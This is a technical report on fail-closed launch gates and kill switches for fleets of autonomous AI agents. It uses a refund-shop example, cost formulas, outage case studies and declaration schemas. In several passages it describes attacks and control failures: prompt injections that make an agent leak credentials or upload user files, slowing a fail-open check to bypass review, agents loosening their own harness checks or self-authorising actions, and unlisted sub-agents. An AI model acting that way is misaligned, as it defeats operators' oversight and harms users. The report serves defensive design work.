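# Fail-closed launch checks and kill switches for fleets of autonomous AI agents

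## Agents, fleets and the points where they can be controlled

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act through tools, such as a payment system or an e-mail account, with little or no human approval of each step. Organisations run agents in groups, and one fault can make a whole group act wrongly at once. Operators have two main controls over such a group. A launch gate is a check that every agent must pass before it starts, and it blocks any agent whose description is incomplete. A kill switch stops one, some or all of the agents, whether or not they cooperate. How well either control works depends on where it is placed between a model's output and a change in the outside world.

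### The model and its harness

On its own, a language model only produces text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that it runs no lasting loop. It becomes an agent only when other software supplies tools to act with and memory, which carries information from one call of the model to the next. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the developer of the Claude models, describes the resulting loop, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs an answer from a person. In the post's example, an employee gives an agent the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the claim. If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look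 up the expense policy, then use what it finds to continue. In practice, an agent differs from an ordinary automated script because it can take such an extra step without a programmer having written it in advance.

Some agents now run around the clock. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI launched agents named Dots, which pursue a user's goals across several applications from their own cloud computers. Users can set rules for when a Dot must ask permission, and OpenAI says that a Dot needs explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data.

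The harness is the software around the model. It passes the model's requests to tools and so determines what the agent can do. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, describes the harness's work as a cycle. The harness assembles a prompt, calls the model, sorts the reply into plain text and tool requests, applies permission rules, carries out the permitted requests, adds the results to the session record and begins again. Anthropic's post uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails, and counts tools separately. The wider sense suits questions of control better, because what an agent can do depends on all the software between the model and the outside.

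Changing the harness can change an agent a great deal even when the model stays the same. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a preliminary result from OpenAI about its own models. In one evaluation, the models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their assigned scope can fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with a research set-up. Gertler and colleagues warn against reading this figure as a general multiplier.

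A harness usually contains both written instructions and enforced rules, which are easy to confuse. The model will probably follow an instruction in its prompt such as "Never refund more than 50 dollars", but harness code that rejects every refund request above 50 dollars works whatever the model produces. Gertler and colleagues describe written guidance as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule", and hold that mandatory checks must not depend on the model's discretion.

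### The path of one refund

Suppose an online shop runs 500 agents that handle refund requests. Each agent issues two refunds a minute, averaging 20 dollars each. The refunds' route described below follows Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about a hosted service that separates the harness, the credentials and the computers running the agent's code.

1. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The harness puts the message, the order record and the shop's refund instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model.
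2. The model returns a structured request to call the refund tool for this order, for 20 dollars.
3. The harness compares the request with its permission rules, which allow it, refuse it or hold it for a person.
4. The harness hands an allowed request to a proxy, an intermediary program, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the token to fetch the real credential, the secret that the payment service accepts, from a vault. The harness itself never holds that credential.
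5. The proxy sends the request across the network to the payment service.
6. The payment service verifies the credential and books the refund.
7. The result travels back to the harness, which records it and includes it in the next prompt.

The booked refund is a side effect, meaning a change that an agent makes outside itself. Until the payment service acts, the shop's money has not moved, and an operator can discard the request with nothing to undo. Later the refund passes its commit point, the moment when the tool that performed the action can no longer withdraw it. After that, no control over the agent can bring the money back.

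Agents also write and run their own code. In Anthropic's design, this code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that credentials never enter. An earlier version kept everything, including credential tokens, in one container (a self-contained software environment). An attacker who hid instructions in a document only had to get the model to read the tokens from its environment, and could then use them to start new sessions without restrictions.

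### Where a control can stand

An operator can intervene at five points on this path.

| Point | What a control does there | In the refund fleet | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Checks the agent's description and refuses an incomplete one | Refuses an agent with no named owner or no refund limit | Anything that changes after the start |
| Before each action | Allows, refuses or holds a single request | Holds refunds above 50 dollars for a person | Wrong refunds that satisfy the rule |
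| At the credential | Withdraws a key or lets it expire | The proxy stops fetching the payment key | Requests already sent, and copies of the key held elsewhere |
| At the network | Blocks traffic by destination | Cuts the route to the payment service | Wrong refunds sent while the route is open |
| At the computer | Stops or isolates the machine | Shuts down the agents' containers | Work that restarts or runs elsewhere |

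*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends controls at most of these points. Before launch, it recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, denying access to any agent or key not in the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. One of its scenarios shows why a check at launch is not enough. An organisation grants a customer-support agent broad access at start-up and never reviews it. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the stored approval, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance therefore also recommends a central policy decision on each action.

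A person can make that decision, though not reliably for long. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Many of those approvals were presumably correct, so the figure does not measure error, but it helped persuade Anthropic to put more effort into limiting what an agent can reach. Limits on reach and rules about actions fail separately, however, as Gertler and colleagues explain. A well-isolated process can still do damage with its legitimate access. For example, a refund agent could misuse its refund tool without leaving its sandbox. An approval rule, in turn, cannot contain a process that has broken out of its isolation.

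The effect of revoking a credential depends on what shares it. If all 500 agents use one payment key, the shop can stop them all by withdrawing the key, but it can't stop just one agent this way, and any other software that relies on the key stops too. Giving each session its own token lets the operator stop one agent or all of them. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, gives each session a token with reduced rights, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

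Claude Cowork also had a network control that worked as designed and still let data out. Its filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's service, which the product needs. Someone showed that a planted file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's key could get the agent to upload a user's documents to the attacker's account at that same address. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token. Correct and incorrect refunds likewise go to the same payment service, so a filter that checks only destinations can either allow all of them or block all of them.

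Shutting down the computer may do little to stop an agent in a modern design. In the hosted service that Anthropic describes, the harness treats a dead container as a failed tool call and reports it to the model, which may try again in a new container. If the harness itself crashes, it can restart from the stored session log and resume at the last event. Engineers built this so that long tasks would survive faults. An operator who wants to stop an agent for good also has to disable this automatic recovery.

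Every control in the table also depends on what security engineers call complete mediation, which means that all side effects must pass through the control. If a refund agent can also send e-mail, and the warehouse issues store credit on request by e-mail, the agent can still get credit issued after its refund tool is blocked.

### What a fleet adds

A fleet is a set of agents run by one operator that usually share models, instructions, credentials or infrastructure. Most fleets are still small. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026), a vendor's survey, gives an average of 12 agents per organisation. Some operations are much larger. The daily figure in Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*, an e-mail security company's account of its own system, equals about 54 completed investigations a minute. According to Homeland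 Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July 2026.

Now suppose that someone edits the refund fleet's shared instructions and reverses the test of eligibility by mistake, so that every refund goes to a customer who is not owed one. The loss per minute is

$$500 \text{ agents} \times 2 \text{ refunds} \times 20 \text{ dollars} = 20{,}000 \text{ dollars},$$

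spread over 1,000 wrong refunds. A single agent with the same fault would lose 40 dollars a minute. If the shop takes half an hour to notice, the single agent has cost it 1,200 dollars and the fleet 600,000. The fault might also be hard to notice, since the fleet pays out 1,000 refunds a minute on a good day too, and an alarm on total spending would stay silent.

The errors here are identical because they come from the same instruction. Sharing of this kind is ordinary. Abnormal AI reports that its teams build agents from a common catalogue and that an improvement to one item reaches every agent that uses it. A mistake in that item would reach all of those agents too.

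Even with sound instructions, copies of one model tend to go wrong together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put groups of identical agents to work on two-choice questions and measured the correlation ρ between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They then computed how many independent forecasters a group of *N* agents is worth:

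$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation ρ of about 0.70, ten agents count as about 1.4 independent ones. Adding agents barely helps because the formula levels off at 1/ρ, so even 500 agents would count as about 1.4. The measured value stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the group grew from 5 agents to 40. Mixing different models lowered ρ to about 0.40, which makes ten agents count as roughly 2.2. These numbers come mostly from small models answering questions about common misconceptions, which may inflate the correlation, so they can't be applied directly to refund decisions.

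Studies of other models support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among larger models and among models from the same company, and concluded that using several models is "not a panacea". *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, found no such effect of a common provider. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. The studies differ on how much changing supplier helps, but neither gives an operator reason to expect that a second supplier would make the errors independent.

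The Australian Signals Directorate suggests a common safeguard, which is to have redundant agents validate each other's outputs. But *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like evidence of reliability. The shop therefore should not count on 499 healthy agents to expose a faulty one.

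Fleets can also grow without anyone deciding to expand them, because an agent may start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The Australian guidance notes that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation. A complete list of agents may be out of date within hours.

The same guidance also says that agent processes "can outpace human monitoring capability". The refund fleet handles 1,000 refunds a minute. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each refund gets through two a minute, so reviewing them all would take 500 reviewers, one for every agent, and the shop would save no labour.

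### The questions the two controls answer

The control plane consists of the systems that launch, configure, authorise and stop agents. The trade publication TechTarget places the kill switch there, outside both the harness and the model's reasoning loop, and claims that an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it. The article does not demonstrate that claim, but a more modest reason is enough to justify the placement, which is that an agent could gradually weaken a stop mechanism it can edit. Gertler and colleagues note that advanced coding agents already write parts of their own harness, and they describe how people could lose control in small steps, as an agent loosens a test, then gives a new tool permission to write, then disables the approval that governed the tool.

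The launch gate controls whether an agent may start. It reads a declaration, a machine-readable statement of what the agent is for, who owns it, what it may access and how to stop it. This report covers fail-closed gates, which block the launch when a check is missing, broken, late or undecided. For the refund fleet, a gate could require a named owner and a refund limit for each of the 500 agents. It would not catch an edit to the shared instructions after launch unless the shop sent the changed agents through the gate again.

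For that case the shop needs a kill switch, which lets the operator stop all the agents. It can end their work for good or pause it, keeping each agent's state so that work can resume. The most important measure is the time to stop, which runs from the decision to halt until the last side effect occurs. With the eligibility test reversed, each minute of that time costs 20,000 dollars.

The kill switch depends on the gate because an operator can send a stop order only to agents it can identify, and the gate is the natural place to record them. If one of the 500 agents has started a sub-agent that never passed the gate and has its own copy of the payment key, the shop can halt every agent on its list and still lose 40 dollars a minute.

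## What "fail-closed" means and what it costs

Launch gates and checks on each action are programs that can crash, lose their connection or fall behind, so their builders have to decide in advance what happens to an agent's request when they do. A fail-closed check refuses the request, and a fail-open check lets it through. In the refund fleet, a broken fail-closed check holds up 1,000 refunds a minute, nearly all of which the shop owes to its customers. A broken fail-open check lets every refund through, including those it was built to stop.

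### When a check gives no usable answer

The two designs behave identically while the check works. They differ only when the harness has no usable answer.

| What goes wrong | Example in the refund fleet | Fail-closed | Fail-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | The harness cannot reach the policy server | Refuses | Pays |
| Error | The check crashes on an order that has no date | Refuses | Pays |
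| Late answer | The check needs five seconds, and the harness waits one | Refuses after one second | Pays after one second |
| Stale answer | The server is down, but the harness has kept a "yes" from this morning | Treats the old "yes" as expired and refuses | Pays on the old "yes" |

Late answers are easy to overlook because a time limit looks like a matter of speed. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, can send each proposed tool use to an outside security service, which answers allow or block. Microsoft writes in a post about the feature that the service has one second to reply, after which the agent assumes approval. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the security company CrowdStrike's guide to connecting its own checker, gives the same limit but describes the result of a timeout as a setting, either allow or block. Kubernetes, which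 many operators use to launch containers, offers a similar choice. If Copilot Studio allows actions after a timeout, an attacker who can slow the security service past one second, perhaps by flooding it with requests, can get actions through without review. If it blocks them, the same attacker can halt the agent's work.

Answers can be stale because harnesses store earlier decisions to save time. A fail-closed design therefore needs an age limit on every stored approval. Leases, which are permissions that expire unless the operator renews them, use the same idea.

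A system that fails closed can refuse an action and then ask a person to decide. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a second model screens actions. Finisky, an outsider who read the code, reports in *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* that the agent treats a malformed reply, an error or a timeout as a "no" and then asks the user to decide. When the screening service is unstable, the user gets many of these questions.

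Neither design helps when the check returns a definite but wrong answer. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a British data centre lost its main power feed on 20 October 2026. Engineers had disconnected a second feed for repairs, but the cable was still live up to the open breaker. The power controller detected that voltage, registered a healthy supply and did not start the generators. For the same reason, it blocked staff when they tried to switch the supply remotely. The batteries ran out within minutes, and customers had disruptions for just over six hours.

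### An old principle and three similar terms

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described this idea in 1975 as "fail-safe defaults," one of eight principles for protecting information. They credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. They argued that a system should begin with no access and define when to grant it, instead of beginning with access and listing exceptions. Saltzer had written almost the same thing in 1974: "Base the protection mechanisms on permission rather than exclusion."

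Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that the designers of a large system will forget some cases. If the system allows only what is on a list of permissions, it refuses a forgotten case and a legitimate user soon complains, whereas a system that blocks only what is on a list of prohibitions allows the case, and nobody may notice in normal use. Their argument concerned missing or faulty rules, but it also applies to a check that is down. The check can't grant permission while it is down, so a system that denies access by default keeps refusing.

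The term "fail-safe" causes confusion because locksmiths use it for almost the opposite of failing closed. A fail-safe door lock releases when the power fails, so that people can get out of a burning building. A fail-secure lock stays locked, which suits the outside of a drugs store, and people inside can usually still leave by turning the handle. Engineers use a third term, "fail-stop", for a machine that halts when it detects its own fault, such as a cash machine that goes out of service when its count of banknotes doesn't add up.

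A fail-closed payment check resembles a fail-secure lock. Whether it is safe depends on what it blocks. A fail-closed valve that springs shut in a power cut is safe on a gas line but dangerous if it cuts off cooling water to a hot furnace.

### When refusing pays

Suppose the check is down and a request arrives. Let *p* be the share of requests that the check ought to refuse, *h* the harm done by each of those, and *b* the benefit of each legitimate request. Letting the request through brings an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)·*b* and an expected harm of *p*·*h*. Refusing it brings neither. The operator should therefore refuse when

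$$p \cdot h > (1-p) \cdot b.$$

If one request in a thousand is bad (*p* = 0.1%) and a legitimate one is worth $5, the right-hand side is $4.995, and refusing is better when a bad request would do more than $4,995 of harm. If one request in a hundred is bad, the threshold falls to $495.

A wrong refund costs the shop only 20 dollars. If the shop values each legitimate refund at 5 dollars in customer goodwill, refusing is better only when more than a fifth of the requests are bad, because *b*/(*b* + *h*) = 5/25. The shop should therefore let refunds through on an ordinary day and refuse them all on a day when someone has reversed the eligibility test, since every refund is then wrong. But it has to choose the setting before it knows which kind of day it will be.

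The inputs to the inequality are easy to get wrong. The relevant *p* is the share of requests that are bad while the check is down, which may be far above the everyday share because an attacker who can crash the check will save bad requests for that moment.

The benefit *b* is only the loss that a refusal would cause. If a customer can get the same refund an hour later, the shop loses only the value of an hour's delay. If that delay costs 5 cents and *p* stays at 0.1%, the threshold drops from about 5,000 dollars to about 50. If the refusal itself does damage, *b* has to include that too.

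The harm *h* is an average, and one disaster can dominate it. If 999 bad requests cost 10 dollars each and the thousandth costs 10 million, the average is about 10,010 dollars, well over the threshold. An operator who has seen only the small losses would estimate 10 dollars and choose to fail open. The rule also gives no extra weight to a loss that bankrupts the operator, so a cautious operator will refuse requests at a value of *h* somewhat below the threshold.

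Saltzer and Schroeder's point about detection adds another term. A fail-closed outage draws complaints within minutes, while a fail-open one may run unnoticed for days. Compared with a working check, failing open loses *p*·*h* per request for as long as the fault lasts, *T*<sub>open</sub>, and failing closed loses (1 − *p*)·*b* per request for its own duration, *T*<sub>closed</sub>. At a steady rate of requests, refusing is better when

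$$p \cdot h \cdot T_{\text{open}} > (1-p) \cdot b \cdot T_{\text{closed}}.$$

If staff notice the refusals after six minutes but would take ten hours to notice a skipped check, the threshold in the first example again falls to about 50 dollars. An alarm that sounds whenever the harness skips a check removes most of this difference in detection time and costs far less than an outage.

### How stoppages add up

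A check that works 99.9% of the time is down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or 43 minutes. If an action must pass five fail-closed checks, all five have to be working. With independent faults, the share of time when they are is

$$0.999^5 \approx 0.995,$$

or 99.5%. The remaining 0.5% comes to about 3.6 hours a month. For the refund fleet that is roughly 216,000 delayed refunds, against 43,000 with a single check.

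Checks that rely on the same database will often fail together. If they fail closed, this overlap reduces the total stoppage, which is back to 43 minutes a month in the extreme case where all five outages coincide. But if they fail open, a single fault removes all five protections at once.

The usual remedy is to run a second copy of the check. If each copy works 99.9% of the time and either one is enough, both are down for only one millionth of the time, or under three seconds a month. This again assumes that the copies fail independently, but two copies running the same program on the same data will crash on the same input.

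### Google Cloud on 12 June 2025

Google ran copies of the same policy check in every region, and they all crashed together. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduced Google's full incident report word for word in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

A program called Service Control checks that each request to Google Cloud's APIs is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. On 29 May 2025, engineers added another quota check, releasing it one region at a time. This would normally expose a fault early, but the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. The new check also lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, which would have let the engineers turn it on gradually.

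At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change containing unintended blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Requests that had to pass through Service Control failed, as they would under a fail-closed design, although the report does not present this as deliberate.

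Engineers had shipped the new check with a "red button" that turned off only that check. The response team started work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout finished within 40. Most of the delay therefore came after the diagnosis, even though the switch already existed.

Recovery then ran into a second problem in the larger regions, where many Service Control tasks restarted at once and overloaded the database table they all read. Service Control lacked adequate randomised exponential backoff, which can prevent such a rush by making each task wait a random and increasingly long time before trying again. Engineers slowed the restarts and moved some of the load to other databases. Full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes in us-central1. In a shorter report, Google (2025) puts the whole incident at three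 hours.

Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts and make it fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. The decision rule supports failing open for quotas, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour usually does little harm. Failing open is riskier for authorisation, because unchecked requests could expose one customer's data to another. Google did not list which checks would fail open.

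The outage could also have made agents harder to stop. Google lists Identity and Access Management, the service customers use to grant and withdraw permissions, among the affected products, and says existing rented infrastructure was not affected. Agents on that infrastructure could have kept running while the service for cutting off their permissions returned errors. The outage also took down Google's status page, which delayed the first notice until about an hour after the crashes began, and some customers lost their own monitoring.

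A safety filter for AI models caused a smaller stoppage on 27 February 2026. Google Cloud attributes it to a configuration change in the safety-filtering service behind all of Google's Gemini models. The filter lost capacity, and customers received more errors than usual for nearly two hours. Google does not say whether it intended requests to fail when the filter could not keep up. A fleet running on the affected service could have stalled even if all its own checks were working.

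### Two studies of checks on agents' actions

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured how such checks affect an agent's work, using 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that its written policy forbids, so an agent can wrongly cancel a booking and receive a success message. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap older model, 78% of the failures produced no error.

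The researchers placed four small programs in front of the tools. Each program checked a proposed change against the database and a fixed rule, then allowed or rejected it. One blocked cancellations that the fare rules did not permit. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not replicate that result and call it only suggestive.

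The researchers made these checks fail-open. If a check crashes, the harness records the error and carries out the agent's request, because the researchers did not want bugs in the checks to cause new wrongful refusals. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where a forbidden change and a wrongful refusal are about equally bad because each results in one failed task. With *h* equal to *b*, the decision rule favours allowing a request unless more than half of all requests are bad. A real airline would have to use its own values for *h* and *b*.

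Failing open protects only against checks that crash, but the bigger problem in this study was checks that ran and gave wrong answers. Reddy and colleagues audited the refusals and found that 40 of the baggage check's 42 were wrong. All 161 of the cancellation check's refusals were right, and that check accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

The same study suggests that failing open does little harm when tools already enforce their own rules. In a simulated shop with such tools, extra checks did not improve the success rate, which went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the range of chance. If the refund shop's payment service itself rejects any refund above 50 dollars, the harness's own check on that limit can fail open with little risk.

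In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost by refusing actions when the rules and the task conflict. In their simulation of military medical evacuation, a planner tries to get a casualty's record to a treatment facility as fast as possible, but rules limit which facilities may receive it. The check tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and permits it only if it breaks no rule there. To isolate the effect of the check, the researchers replaced the language model with a scripted planner that did not know the rules.

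Without the check, the planner delivered the record in all 400 episodes but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the check, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of episodes. The planner could respond to a refusal by trying another facility or seeking the missing authority, and it made a permitted delivery in 248 of the 308 episodes with a refusal. The check added a median of two tool calls.

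In 79 of the 400 episodes no permitted route existed, so a correct check had to refuse and let the mission fail. The planner gave up in only 60 episodes, and Kekatos and colleagues attribute all 60 to the lack of a permitted facility. They do not explain the other 19. The simulation also varied whether the record held protected details, and in those episodes it may have held none, so the restrictions did not apply. Either way, the 15-point drop in deliveries reflects how often the researchers made the mission impossible within the rules, not errors by the check. Another operator's share of impossible missions could be much higher or lower.

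In a small trial with an actual language model, the check also refused calls during harmless work. It averaged 4.6 refusals per episode when nobody was attacking the agent and 2.4 when somebody was. The model was small and each condition had only 12 episodes, so the exact figures mean little.

This check can also return a doubtful answer, for instance when certain words in a record suggest that it contains personal details but it has no official marking. The operator chooses whether the check refers doubtful cases to a person or refuses them. Under the first setting, one of nine test attacks went to a person. Under the stricter setting, the check refused all nine attacks and none of the nine harmless sequences, but nine sequences are too few to show that this setting doesn't block harmless work.

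### An ambulance dispatcher with its policy server down

Suppose an agent dispatches ambulances for a city, and the server that checks its requests goes down. A fail-closed rule for the whole system would leave callers without ambulances, while a fail-open rule would let the agent cancel ambulances already on their way to patients. The example below applies the decision rule to four of the agent's actions separately, using invented figures.

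| Action | Share bad (*p*) | Harm if bad (*h*) | Benefit if legitimate (*b*) | *p*·*h* | (1 − *p*)·*b* | With the server down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the nearest free ambulance | 1% | $2,000 | $20,000 | $20 | $19,800 | Allow |
| Cancel an ambulance on its way | 1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $990 | Refuse |
| Send the patient's record to the assigned crew | 0.1% | $10,000 | $500 | $10 | about $500 | Allow |
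| Send the record to an outside address | 5% | $10,000 | $20 | $500 | $19 | Refuse |

The figures could be wrong by a factor of five without changing any of the four decisions. The two record transfers might use the same tool, so a setting for each tool would still be too coarse, and the harness has to check the recipient as well.

Some agent products already sort actions this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. A fail-closed rule needs roughly this sorting, because these actions have a large *h*.

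The dispatcher's operator has to do the sorting in advance and store the result where the harness can read it without the policy server. Otherwise the harness can't read the list of exceptions during an outage. The permitted actions also need limits. One unnecessary ambulance costs 2,000 dollars, but the harm from each further dispatch rises steeply, and an agent that sends all the city's ambulances to one address leaves everyone else without cover. A local limit, such as two ambulances per call, keeps *h* near the value that justified failing open.

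If a human dispatcher can take over within thirty seconds, refusing the agent's request only delays the ambulance by that long instead of preventing its dispatch, and failing closed may become the better choice even for sending help. Claude Code similarly returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. This kind of fallback works only while people can keep up, and four dispatchers cannot handle hundreds of calls at once.

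Sometimes the check refuses an action that turns out to be necessary, such as cancelling an ambulance whose crew has crashed. The operator then needs break-glass access, a logged emergency route around the check. The agent must not be able to open that route itself. Kekatos and colleagues found this weakness in their own simulation, where the agent could use the tools for granting permission. It could authorise the release of a record and then release it. They fixed this by recording who issued each authorisation and ignoring any that came from the agent.

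## What an agent must declare before launch

A launch gate refuses any agent whose declaration is incomplete, so an operator must first decide what a complete declaration contains. The operator must also decide how far to trust it, because a complete declaration can still be wrong about the agent. In July 2026, Anthropic found that test environments it had described as sealed were open to the internet.

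### The fields and the failures they prevent

The table lists the fields a declaration needs, with entries for one agent in the refund fleet.

| Field | Entry for a refund agent | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Refund parcels that never arrived or arrived damaged | Nobody can tell misuse from normal work |
| Accountable owner | A named person at the shop | An alarm sounds and nobody has the authority to act |
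| Model and version | The exact model release and version of the instructions | Someone changes the agent after its approval |
| Tools and data | Refund tool, order records, the payment proxy | The agent has a route around its controls |
| Credentials and their expiry | Its own payment token, with an end date | A copied key works for months |
| Spending and rate limits | 50 dollars per refund, four refunds a minute | A fault spends without a ceiling |
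| Permission to start other agents | None | Sub-agents run that are on nobody's list |
| Monitoring | Where the logs go and who receives alarms | A fault runs unnoticed |
| Stop method and tested time to stop | Revoke the token at the proxy, 20 seconds | Staff look for the switch during the emergency |
| State to preserve | Open claims and the last request sent | A restarted agent pays the same refund twice |
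| Expiry date | 30 November 2026 | A forgotten agent keeps its access |

Some of these numbers are most useful in combination. The refund limit, the rate limit and the time to stop set a ceiling on what the shop can lose after someone decides to halt the fleet:

$$500 \text{ agents} \times 4 \text{ refunds a minute} \times 50 \text{ dollars} \times \tfrac{20}{60} \text{ minute} \approx 33{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

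If any of the three is blank, the shop can't work out the ceiling. If the time to stop is really nine minutes, the ceiling is 900,000 dollars. The time to stop should therefore come from a drill in which staff halt the agent and measure how long it takes, not from an engineer's estimate.

Operators can use the purpose field as a reference. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. This works only if the baseline is specific. "Help customers" covers almost anything, including a refund for a change of mind, which the entry in the table clearly excludes.

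The same guidance recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. It would also stop agents from delegating work without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Without that record, the shop could revoke a refund agent's token but miss the access the agent had passed on.

### What registries and schemas require in 2026

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a service that gives agents their own identities, requires at least one sponsor when someone creates an agent identity, but does not require a stop method. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. Microsoft uses "owner" for a technical administrator, who is optional. A sponsor can be a group, and one agent can have up to 100 sponsors, so the rule does not ensure that any particular person will respond to an alarm.

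Sponsors can disable an agent's identity, which gives them a kill switch, but Microsoft doesn't require anyone to declare or test it before launch. Microsoft's page states in one place that sponsors can re-enable a disabled identity and in another that only owners can.

Operators can create many agents from one Microsoft template, called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, the blueprint holds the credentials, and all of its agents inherit the permissions granted to it. An accurate declaration therefore has to list inherited permissions as well as those granted directly to the agent.

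The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a common format that lets agents find and message each other. Each agent publishes a card, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as "a self-describing manifest". The reference site specification.website lists the required fields as name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, input and output formats, and skills. The provider, the organisation behind the agent, is optional. Google Cloud's field list does not include an accountable person or a way to stop the agent.

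A2A has a command for cancelling a task. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* explains that, if the agent supports the command, the caller should expect no more updates about that task. The task could still have side effects after the updates stop.

These omissions make sense for a card meant to help other agents connect. But an operator who uses A2A cards as launch declarations has to add the owner, limits, stop method and expiry date.

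### Present, well-formed, consistent and true

A field is present if someone has filled it in, and well-formed if software can read it in the required format. It is consistent if it agrees with the other fields, and true if it matches the world. The declaration below, for one of the 500 refund agents, has one defect of each kind.

```yaml
agent: refund-214
purpose: Refund parcels that never arrived or arrived damaged
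owner:
model: model-x, release 2026-09-01
instructions: refund-rules, version 41
tools: [read_order, issue_refund, start_agent]
data: [order records]
network: [payment-proxy, order-database]
credential: refund-214-token
credential_expires: 2026-11-31
max_refund_dollars: 50
max_refunds_per_minute: 4
may_start_agents: false
alarms_to: refunds-on-call
stop_method: revoke refund-214-token at the payment proxy
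tested_stop_seconds: 20
keep_on_stop: [open claims, last refund request]
expires: 2026-11-30
```

The owner field is blank, one date is given as November 31, which does not exist, and the agent has a tool for starting other agents although it is not allowed to start any. The agent's container can also reach the shop's mail server, which the network field omits. This fourth defect cannot be found by reading the declaration alone.

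| Defect | Missing property | Check that catches it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank owner | Present | Look for empty required fields | The field |
| 31 November | Well-formed | Read the value as a calendar date | The field and its format |
| `start_agent` is listed, but starting agents is forbidden | Consistent | Compare the two fields | The whole declaration |
| The mail server is reachable but unlisted | True | Try to connect to it from the agent's container | The running environment |

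Each check misses defects that the others catch. If an engineer enters "to be decided" as the owner, the entry passes the check for empty fields. If the engineer names a real employee who left last month, the entry also passes the format check. Only a comparison with the staff directory would show the problem, and that depends on the directory being accurate.

Published validators mostly cover the two simplest properties. Capiscio's tool for checking A2A cards requires, among other things, a non-empty name and a valid HTTPS address. An address can satisfy that rule even if no agent answers there.

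The mail server matters because the agent can still use it to reach store credit by e-mail. If the shop revoked the payment token in an emergency, the declared stop method would work as described but leave this route open.

### Defaults that hide a missing decision

A completeness check is useful because a blank field shows that nobody has made a decision. If software fills the blank before the check runs, the check always passes and the missing decision stays hidden.

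Docs.rs' *ra2a 0.10.1* documents a third-party A2A library that can fill in an agent card's required version without the programmer choosing it. The library's basic function for creating a card asks for a name, a description and the interfaces, then sets the version to "1.0.0" automatically. If a shop later finds a fault in one release of its refund agent, it can't rely on the version number to find the affected copies, because sound and faulty releases may both be numbered 1.0.0.

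Microsoft's service has a more reasonable default. When a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the service makes that user the sponsor. The user is a real person with some connection to the agent, but may not realise that they are now accountable for it. If an application creates an agent without a user, the application must name a sponsor. The gate for a high-risk fleet should require a named sponsor in both cases.

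Silently correcting invalid values causes similar trouble. Some date software turns 31 November into 1 December instead of rejecting it. In the refund declaration, that would produce a valid token that outlasts the declaration by a day.

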